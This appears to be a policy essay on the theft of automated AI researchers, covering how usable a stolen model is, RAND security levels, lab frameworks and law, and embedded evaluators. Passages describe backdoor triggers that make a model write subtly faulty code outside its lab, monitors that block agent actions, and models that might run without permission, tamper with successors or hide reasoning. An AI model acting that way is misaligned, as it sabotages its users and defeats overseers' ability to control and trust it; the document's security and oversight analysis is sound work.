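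The formula's exponents are guesses, and other guesses differ widely. The formula implies that doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress as a whole. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight, and reads Anthropic's own estimate as about 40, which it doubts. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 15 to 20%, because engineering is only part of the labour and progress also depends on experiments and other inputs.

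If Anthropic's estimate is right, the boost is hard to get, but a thief with few agents loses less of it, because most of the owner's agents would add very little. If the stolen researcher doubles its owner's pace, a thief with a tenth as many agents would get about 35% of the owner's boost, compared with 13% under Tadepalli's formula.

### Can small experiments find big advances?

A thief short of chips would want its agents to make discoveries on small models and then apply them to large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that this would miss the most valuable discoveries. He calls an advance "compute-independent" if it helps small models, and "compute-dependent" if it helps only with a lot of computing power.

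Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab added known methods to a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. They measured how much more computing power the model would have needed to predict text equally well without each method. Without three compute-independent methods, it would have needed about 3.5 times as much. The transformer, a compute-dependent advance, reduces the computing power needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from better algorithms so far.

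One of his examples is multi-query attention, a method that reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew.

The researcher Tom Davidson objects, by Josephson's account, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress in algorithms has not slowed even though there are fewer truly frontier-scale training runs worldwide. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to show whether a method is promising at scale.

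That reply brings the two positions closer. A large Chinese developer can find a few hundred chips for one experiment, but it can't run as many experiments at once as its American rivals. If each experiment takes 200 chips, a developer with 20,000 chips for research can run 100 at a time, while one with 2,000 can run ten. Better agents could help the smaller developer choose which ten to run, but the agents would still have to wait for the results.

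The evidence for Josephson's 99% is thin. Nearly all the compute-dependent gains his team found came from the transformer and its derivatives, so the figure depends heavily on one invention. The team also left out post-training, which takes many experiments but often uses smaller models, so a thief with few chips might do better there.

DeepSeek-V3 supports both sides. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, but DeepSeek made them work with far fewer chips than its American rivals had.

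METR looked for a shortage of computing power for experiments at Anthropic and did not find one, according to the findings Zvi quotes. A thief with a tenth of Anthropic's chips could not count on having enough.

Stealing the victim's experiment records would partly make up for this, because they would show which methods had already worked at scale. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details cut from METR's report risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the records cover only what the victim has already tried, so the thief would still need chips to test the stolen researcher's new ideas.

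### Tools around the model

An AI agent works through a harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Changing the harness can greatly change the results. In ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, the model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

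The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. In the runs where Astra solved the game with both harnesses, it finished about 3.7 times as fast with OpenAI's features and used 49% fewer tokens. If a thief could reduce token use by a similar amount in research, it could run almost twice as many agents on the same chips.

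OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the two features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. It also lost access to its oldest moves once the record grew too long.

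These results don't show how much a harness matters in research. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while a research project may last for weeks and end without a clear answer. ARC Prize also deliberately kept its standard harness minimal to compare models fairly, so a serious thief wouldn't choose it. OpenAI openly recommends the two settings to its customers, and a thief with the weights could write its own version of both. The gap between the scores therefore shows how much a neglected harness hurts performance, but not how much a thief would be held back by lacking the victim's harness.

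A thief would take longer to replace the tools that connect agents to a lab's code, experiment records and computer clusters. Developers that already use agents could adapt their own tools, and the stolen model could help. When ARC Prize let Astra run code during the games, Astra wrote its own tools, including a program to find routes through a maze and another to predict how patrols would move.

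Further theft could remove most of this limit. A lab's software takes up far less space than the weights, and Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the lab's secrets already. The thief would still need to rewrite some of the software for its own chips and systems.

The thief would also need skilled staff, whom it can't copy. According to Zvi, Anthropic's employees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. Someone has to choose worthwhile problems and notice when an agent's result is wrong. A rival lab already employs such people, but an intelligence agency would probably have to borrow them. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, which would make a shortage of staff matter less.

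### Trusting a stolen model

The secret phrase that Banerjee suggests for identifying a stolen model is one kind of hidden trigger. A lab could, in principle, also use such a trigger for sabotage, for example by training the model to write subtly faulty code when it runs outside the lab's network.

A thief could not rule out a hidden trigger by testing. The trigger could be six words drawn at random from a list of 2,000, which allows 64 billion billion possible phrases, or it could be a date or a file name. More training might weaken the trigger, but the thief couldn't be sure it was gone.

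The thief could still limit the damage by checking the agents' work. If it ran 15,000 agents and used a tenth of them only for checking, *s* would fall only from 0.60 to 0.55 under the formula. The checkers should come from a different model, since copies of the stolen one might have the same trigger. Severe sabotage would show up when a new model performed badly, but the thief might never notice a flaw that made each model slightly worse than it could have been.

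Hidden triggers are therefore a weak deterrent for a state that badly wants the model. A sabotage trigger could also go off by accident and damage the lab's own research. A lab could get some of the benefit without the risk by letting potential thieves believe its models contain triggers, whether or not they do.

An identifying mark matters less to a thief that runs the stolen model in private. But if the thief trained its own public models on the stolen model's output, those models could pick up recognisable habits, as Kimi K3 may have done from Claude. The thief could reduce this risk by using the stolen model to design experiments and keeping the text it writes out of the public models' training data.

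Anthropic doesn't fully trust its own agents, and passes every action by those on its main platform through an automatic monitor. According to Raj, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or more than 20,000. A thief would need a monitor too, partly because a stray agent that contacted an outside service could reveal the theft. Cutting the agents off from the internet would reduce that danger, but also deny them papers and software that might help them.

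The thief could steal the monitor too. Stolen training records might reveal a hidden trigger, but the lab could keep any record of the trigger elsewhere, and the thief would never know whether it had seen all the records.

### How much could different thieves use?

The ranges below are judgements based on the formula for the effect of chips, adjusted for the difficulties with tools, staff and trust.

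| Thief | Agents it could probably run | Range for *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Rival frontier lab | 15,000 or more | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Large state programme | 3,000 to 15,000 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Small state | A few hundred at most | 0 to 0.1 |

A rival frontier lab has most of what it needs, including engineers who already work with agents. Its main problem is secrecy. Because it could face prosecution, it would have to hide the model's source from most of its staff, so fewer of them could use it. The lab probably also has its own automated researcher, in which case it gains only whatever the stolen one can do better.

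The range for a large state programme assumes that it works with one of the country's leading developers. Where the programme falls in that range depends mostly on how many chips the government can gather in one place and whether its spies also steal tools and experiment records. With enough chips and both the tools and the records, it could reach 0.5 or a little more. If the developer had only its own chips, 0.1 is more likely. At 0.3, near the middle of the range, stealing a researcher with *b* = 2 would add about 7 months of progress over a year, compared with 12 at the 0.5 used in the earlier example.

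A small state might have enough agents for its few researchers, but it could not run many experiments that each need hundreds of chips. It could use the agents to adapt small open-weight models, which takes far less computing power. Even if *s* were much higher than 0.1, the state would be speeding up a very small research programme, so it would probably benefit more from using the stolen model for hacking or intelligence work.

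## What security does the threat call for, and what have labs promised?

The companies and states that could do the most with a stolen automated researcher are also among the most capable thieves. A rival lab that hired industrial spies would fall in RAND's grade OC3, while a large state programme could draw on OC4 or OC5 operations. The leading labs have published policies that tie security to how much AI research a model can do. But most of the strongest measures in those policies are recommendations for the whole industry, and they cover weights much better than research outputs.

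### Guarding the weights

RAND's 2024 study gives a benchmark for each weight security level (WSL), listing the measures a lab would probably need to stop the matching grade of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. WSL2 consists mainly of good security practice throughout the company and is not meant to stop insiders. The table shows how the next three levels differ.

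| | WSL3 | WSL4 | WSL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it should stop | Crime syndicates and insiders | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Storage | A few central, restricted systems | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A network with no outside connection, except for models that serve customers |
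| Access | Through software that makes copying harder | Through specialised hardware | Supervised for everyone |
| Suppliers | As secure as the lab itself | Audited hardware and a short list of approved software | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At WSL3, the lab has to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. It therefore cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and the amount of software that handles them. Staff can still use the model, but only through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

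At WSL4, the lab builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software. One is confidential computing, which uses special chip features to seal off the weights while the model is running. It was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024, but the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step.

The extra layers matter because a state may know many unpublished software flaws. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer. The attacker would get through two layers 9% of the time, four layers 0.8% of the time and eight layers less than 0.01% of the time. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one flaw opens several layers, those layers count as a single layer.

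The benchmarks are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the WSL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND points out that a product model has to stay available online, which limits how far a lab can isolate it. An automated researcher used only inside the lab should be easier to isolate because it has no outside customers. But its agents need code, data and experimental results, and employees need to direct them, so an isolated network would have to contain much of the lab's research as well as the model.

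### Why size protects weights but not ideas

A limit on how fast data can leave works well against the theft of a large file. Suppose a lab lets 40 kilobytes a second leave the machines that hold its model, which is enough for about 10,000 tokens of text. At that rate, the 2 terabytes in Dean's forecast would take 19 months to copy, and the model would be badly out of date by the end. But Dean thought a kilobyte a month would reveal a useful share of the lab's newest secrets, and a kilobyte could leave in a fortieth of a second.

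A stricter limit would not help, because at a thousandth of the current limit the kilobyte would still get out in 25 seconds, and the model would be too slow to use.

Even for weights, the defence has weaknesses. The cap has to cover every machine with a copy, and a busy lab has many. A model one-tenth the size would take two months to steal instead of 19. RAND's experts debated such caps heatedly. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect honest users, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate work.

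The security of a small secret depends on how few people know it. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the staff with broad access to a lab's secrets secretly worked for the other side, a rate loosely based on spies in the Manhattan Project. If each employee independently has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, a group of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of containing none. That chance is 61% for a group of 100 and 90% for a group of 20. The real odds are probably worse for the most important groups, because a spy would try to join those.

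### Guarding the research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartments the main defence for algorithmic insights. A compartment is a body of secret work that only listed people may see. Each of their insight security levels (ISLs) includes the weight protections of the same number, so a lab at ISL3 would also have the WSL3 protections. The insight levels, like the weight levels, rest on expert judgement, in this case mainly from a workshop with 20 participants.

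ISL2 mostly requires what well-run companies already do. Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, without formal rules about who belongs to which group. The company encrypts devices that hold research, trains staff to protect it and follows a set procedure when someone leaves. It also controls which of its own insights it uses to train models.

At ISL3 the lab formalises these habits. It labels documents by sensitivity, gives each compartment a name and a list of members, and has its computers enforce the lists. Staff can't use personal devices or removable drives for AI research, and software restricts copying and screenshots. An insider-threat programme screens new employees, runs spot checks and looks for unusual account activity. These measures target insiders such as Linwei Ding.

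ISL4 calls for networks with no outside connection for the most sensitive work. Encryption separates the compartments of research, so even an administrator in one can't read the files of another. Access to the most valuable insights requires at least two people. ISL4 also calls for soundproofed and shielded rooms, restrictions on foreign travel, and remote work only from approved places. If a state places a spy on the staff, that person should be able to learn only one part of the research.

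At ISL5, staff need a government security clearance or an equivalent check, and nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. All work on the protected insights takes place at approved secure sites, which may include living quarters. Each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels, so one compromised supplier can't expose them all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the ban on belonging to two compartments is particularly hard to apply to AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

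Some of the experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms were worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for protection against states. Both groups largely accepted that the highest levels of security would be expensive and disruptive. They disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify that.

AI agents complicate this system because they can carry knowledge across compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access could show employees material they aren't allowed to see. A lab could run a separate copy of the model in each compartment, each with its own memory. But the copies would share the same weights, so if the lab had trained the model on records from every compartment, any copy might reveal those records. Control over training data starts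 at ISL2, but it would matter much more in a lab that trains its automated researcher on its own experiments.

### What Google recommends

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might have. For models that could give serious help with hacking, mass manipulation or weapons of mass destruction, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state.

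The recommended levels for AI research are higher. If Google has used a model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates, the model should have level 3 security. If a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost, it should have level 4.

Google justifies level 4 on the grounds that a thief who stole a fully automated researcher and had enough computing power could soon have models much more powerful than the stolen one. That could be catastrophic if nobody had a defence against them. Google thinks this danger warrants exceptional security even if it slows innovation.

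Google's case for stopping at level 3 for partial automation is more debatable. Google expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so someone who stole only the weights would get less of the benefit. Google counts this as a reason to avoid security that would greatly slow its research.

This is the same idea as a low usable share, *s*, and good evidence supports it, since the software around a model can greatly change its results. But a rival lab has its own workflows, and a spy who can reach the weights may also be able to reach the tools and experiment records. If workflows produce much of the speed-up, a lab should protect them more carefully, yet the framework sets a security level only for the weights.

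The framework also leaves Google a lot of discretion. It puts no number on "substantially", and it adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the detailed benchmarks. Google can accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better. The framework says its recommendations will work only if every leading developer follows them.

Another problem is that a model reaches the first threshold only once progress has already sped up, and by then the lab may have been using it for months. Google sets earlier "alert thresholds" to give itself some warning. It requires a full assessment of a new model before its first release to outsiders, and also checks models during development. The checks during development matter more for an automated researcher, because Google might never release it.

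### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A model meets the policy's threshold for automated research if it passes either of two tests. It passes the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

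The second test is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which better methods and more computing power together make training nine times as effective. At double the pace, training would become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in one year. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, just short of a doubling, with a range of uncertainty that extended well above 2.

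Anthropic thinks a developer that crosses this threshold should have to make a strong argument that theft of its weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backed the thief. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft.

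Anthropic does not promise to reach level 4 by itself. At the threshold, it plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. At least one outside expert is to review the published results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was stricter. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic describes the original principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model became capable enough, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 revision the policy's most significant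 update yet.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused to improve its protections and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Some of Anthropic's commitments therefore apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. This reasoning supports conditions on pausing more strongly than conditions on security, because a lab that secures its own weights makes their theft less likely whatever its competitors do, although a thief may then turn to a less careful lab.

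Anthropic also suggests that developers bound by the same credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Such a regime might deter a company from ordering a theft, but it would do less to stop an employee from copying files before changing jobs.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then requires security that meets its own High standard, which does not correspond to a RAND level. A model reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, or when it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development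 at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

| Developer | Threshold | Security for the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI has substantially sped up progress | RAND level 3 | Recommendation, with discretion |
| Google | A model can do any research team's work | RAND level 4 | Recommendation, with discretion |
| Anthropic | A model can replace all researchers, or progress doubles | About RAND level 4 | Recommendation for the industry |
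| Anthropic | The same | Security research and full logging | Company plan |
| OpenAI (2025) | A model equals a research engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's High standard | Requirement |
| OpenAI (2025) | Full automation, or progress five times as fast | Unspecified; development halts until OpenAI defines it | Requirement |

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore all call for more security as models take over more of their research. Google and Anthropic reserve level 4 for very advanced automation, and neither promises it unconditionally. OpenAI's promise to halt is firmer, but it doesn't specify how good the security would have to be.

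Level 4 may also be too low. RAND designed it to stop only the standard operations of state agencies. If a state made stealing a leading lab's automated researcher one of its few top priorities, the lab would need level 5. No government has said where such a model would rank, but a state would probably make it a top priority if it could add months of progress every year.

### What the law requires

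A lab can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The code defines a "state-of-the-art" framework as one that goes beyond best practice (METR, 2025).

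To guard against theft, each signatory to the code agrees to state which attackers, including insiders, its security is meant to stop, and to protect its models and their physical infrastructure accordingly. The code sets no RAND security level. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from it. Signatories must also report serious security breaches involving the theft of weights, normally within five days.

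California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The requirement also covers models that a lab uses only internally. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because precise ones are easier to break.

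California's law does little to expose thefts, because developers have to report the theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. A foreign agency that secretly used a stolen model for research would probably cause neither. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### Promises about research outputs

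These rules and policies focus on weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies, lists "model weight security" among the elements they share. The levels that Google and Anthropic recommend also apply to weights, and neither company ties an ISL, or anything like one, to research automation.

Anthropic's plan to log all critical development work comes closest. It could help the company notice an employee collecting research records. But a thief would want a central log of everything the lab has tried more than anything else, so Anthropic would have to guard it at least as well as its weights.

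Labs have strong commercial reasons to protect their research even without promising to, and they may do much more than they promise. But the lack of a promise to protect research still matters, because a steady supply of recent research could help a capable rival even more than a stolen automated researcher.

### How secure are the labs now?

A company's policy is weak evidence of its actual security. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they assessed the frameworks before Google and Anthropic revised theirs in 2026.

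Several companies measured risk partly by comparison with their competitors, as Google does when it accepts security equal to that of similar models. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry, with each company citing the others' standards to justify its own.

In a forecast, Dean estimated that the actual security of OpenAI and Anthropic was at WSL2 in December 2024, mainly because around 1,000 employees at such companies seemed able to work with the weights. Dean thought Google might be at WSL3. Dean rated the protection of secrets much lower, and thought even a fairly amateur attempt might obtain important insights. Dean did not inspect any of the companies, and their security has probably changed a good deal since.

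In anonymous polls that Dean ran at workshops, security professionals broadly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend AI security workshops may be more worried than most, but they also know more about the defences.

Outside audits would be better evidence than either policies or forecasts. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Developing methods to audit AI companies and their systems ranked seventh in importance. Three of the paper's contributors disclosed that they work for Irregular, which sells such audits.

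Auditors could report only whether a lab met a given security level for its weights and for its research outputs, without publishing its weaknesses. Investors and governments could then compare labs without helping thieves find the easiest target.

### Work towards level 5

In 2024 RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach level 5, partly because the necessary equipment did not exist. A lab can lock away a model that nobody is using, but it needs a way to run a model for customers without exposing the weights. RAND recommended developing a tamper-resistant device for this purpose, similar to those that banks and other companies use to guard encryption keys. Those devices carry out operations with a key without ever releasing it.

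The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a secure module for weights eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. Their first priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems. Deterrence threatens the thief with consequences instead of making theft less likely to succeed, as a security level does. A deterrence strategy depends on finding out who was responsible, which is hard when a state keeps a stolen model to itself.

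The SL5 Task Force has been working since 2025 on what labs would need to reach level 5. Anthropic's planned research on security has a similar aim. Neither effort can do everything without governments. Private companies can't issue government clearances, for example, and they have less access than governments to intelligence about foreign spies. RAND expected that labs would need help from the national security community, and the professionals in Dean's polls mostly agreed.

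Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings, staff vetting and separate supply chains can take years to put in place, and advise labs that may need them to start early. Dean estimated that even a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to raise a lab's protection of its weights from WSL3 to WSL5. On that estimate, reaching WSL5 by March 2028, OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher, would require such an effort to begin by March 2027 at a lab already at WSL3.

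## Could tighter security make matters worse?

A lab at RAND's security level 5 would be much harder to steal from, but it would do research more slowly and give outsiders less chance to check its work. Some people also doubt that keeping a powerful model within one company is a good aim.

### What security costs

The lower insight levels impose little burden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet ISL1 and ISL2, and that defence contractors already follow rules like those of ISL3. The burden rises sharply at ISL4. A lab would have to replace its hardware at short, fixed intervals and review what staff publish or post on social media. It would also have to make staff report relationships and take holidays, because a stand-in might notice something odd. At ISL5 the rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

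ISL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run on computers outside the lab's control. These assistants receive the code they work on, so another company could end up holding the lab's secrets. A leading lab could run its own agents on its own machines and lose little. MiniMax, which American agencies say used Anthropic's Claude Code to develop its software, would have to find or build a replacement. The ban is therefore hardest on developers that trail the leaders, which probably have fewer secrets worth stealing.

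RAND's experts disagreed about whether the highest security levels were worthwhile. The earlier invented example of the year after a theft gives a rough way to judge. In that year the leader makes 36 months of progress, and stealing its automated researcher adds 12 months to the rival's progress. If better security cuts the chance of that theft from 50% to 10%, it denies the rival an average of 4.8 months of progress. The leader therefore gains if the security slows its research by less than about 13%. A steady feed of stolen research outputs adds 24 months, so the same cut in risk would justify a slowdown of up to about 27%.

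This calculation counts only the lead. The damage that a thief could do with the model is a reason to accept a larger slowdown.

### Why a lab may do too little

A lab pays for its own security, but a theft can also harm people outside the company. Suppose a $100 million programme cuts the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $500 million, the programme saves it only $50 million on average, so the lab has no financial reason to pay for it. If the thief would also do $2 billion of damage to everyone else, the programme saves the lab and everyone else a combined $250 million on average.

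Competition adds to the problem, since a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Industry-wide rules would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones.

RAND studied how such rules work in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and concluded that they need a capable institution to run them, along with security requirements, compliance checks and a means of enforcement. AI law is weak on security requirements, since the EU's code doesn't specify a security level and California lets each company write its own framework.

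Others want the government to help with the work itself. The Cipher Brief argues that companies can't secure their internal models alone. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says level 5 could take five years of research and a massive investment, and favours a partnership between government and industry. Dean's shorter estimate of 12 months assumed a top-priority government effort at a lab already at WSL3. The post accepts that government involvement has risks. For example, a government that guards a lab's models might also gain control over how the lab uses them.

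### Secrecy and the motive to steal

Some protections against theft also close off lawful ways for rivals to learn from a lab. Publication review delays or stops papers, and a strict non-disclosure agreement makes a departing employee less useful to a rival. If rivals can learn less by lawful means, they have more to gain from stealing, as the substitution model showed. More attempts at theft could then lead the lab to become more secretive.

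A lab's secrecy can increase its losses from theft and still protect its lead. With that model's numbers, cutting the lawful share from 80% to 40% triples what a successful thief gains, from 20 to 60. Suppose secrecy also halves the chance of success, from 30% to 15%. A state that keeps trying would then steal 9 on average instead of 6, but its total from lawful means and theft combined would fall from 86 to 49.

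Protecting weights mostly avoids this problem. A lab can tighten a cap on the data leaving its machines without giving rivals a new reason to steal, because the cap doesn't delay papers or prevent anyone from changing jobs. The problem is greater when labs protect research outputs. A lab could reduce it by publishing methods after a delay, as DeepMind does with some papers, once the methods no longer give the lab much of an advantage.

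### Should anyone be able to run away with the lead?

If only one lab or country has an automated researcher, it may get so far ahead that nobody can restrain it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has suggested that it may be best for major nations to have access to one another's competing models. His main reason is that uncertainty encourages racing. If a cautious government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is far ahead, it will invest more, and the rival will notice and do the same. Habryka also thinks a developer has less reason to rush if it expects others to catch up almost immediately. He was not confident in this view, and said he didn't know whether protecting models from theft makes a race better or worse.

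Habryka compares this to nuclear weapons, where countries race less if they can verify the size of each other's arsenals. But a spy who steals a model to find out what it can do gets the model itself, not just information about it, as a weapons inspector would. Unlike a warhead, a model that can automate AI research also helps the thief build the next one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues instead for tighter security. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he warns that labs with insecure weights are in effect building advanced AI for the Chinese Communist Party, and perhaps even for North Korea. Theft favours states with good spies and plenty of chips, and leaves most other countries as far behind as before.

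The danger from smaller thieves depends on what they want to do. Habryka thinks they pose little threat because dangerous uses would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which is hard to hide. This argument is plausible for thieves who want to do AI research. But someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon might need only a few answers from the model and could then delete it.

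Much of the disagreement depends on which disaster people think is more likely. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy and argues for protecting model weights, accepts that more competing projects would be better if AI is unlikely to escape human control and people are likely to use it to seize power. Even then, theft is a poor remedy, because it limits the leader's power only by giving the same power to whoever has the best spies. Outside inspection could limit what a lab does without giving its model to anyone.

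### Letting evaluators in

Rules that keep spies out of a compartment can also keep out people who might notice the lab doing something dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in this, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

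*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which is itself an evaluator, argues that testing a model shortly before release is too late, because a model used inside a lab could start running without permission or tamper with its successor long before then. If a lab never releases its automated researcher, that test would never happen.

Labs fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching. To judge a model's risk, evaluators also need some of the information that labs most want to hide, which has led to arguments and redactions.

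Model architecture is a particularly difficult case because a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, leaving evaluators less to check. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating a suspected leak about its designs. The researchers say they had raised concerns internally about designs that would make models harder to understand or control. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

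Anthropic has given six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI began more cautiously. In the summer of 2026 it ran a three-week trial with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

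| | METR at Anthropic | Summer trial at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Two people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Internal code and documents, with escorts and devices that stayed on site | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| What the lab may ask to redact | Narrow categories, including details of model architecture | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
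| May evaluators discuss the redactions publicly? | Yes | Not on their own | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

A lab can limit what an evaluation gives away by making specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this design. At OpenAI, for instance, Apollo is to assess the claim that training did not encourage models to work against their developers' intentions, and its verdict would reveal less than the training records behind the claim.

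But if the lab redacts the evidence, the public has to trust the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

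Even a non-profit evaluator may hold back if it needs the lab's permission to return. After investigating the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood stood by their findings. But according to Reuters, they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report.

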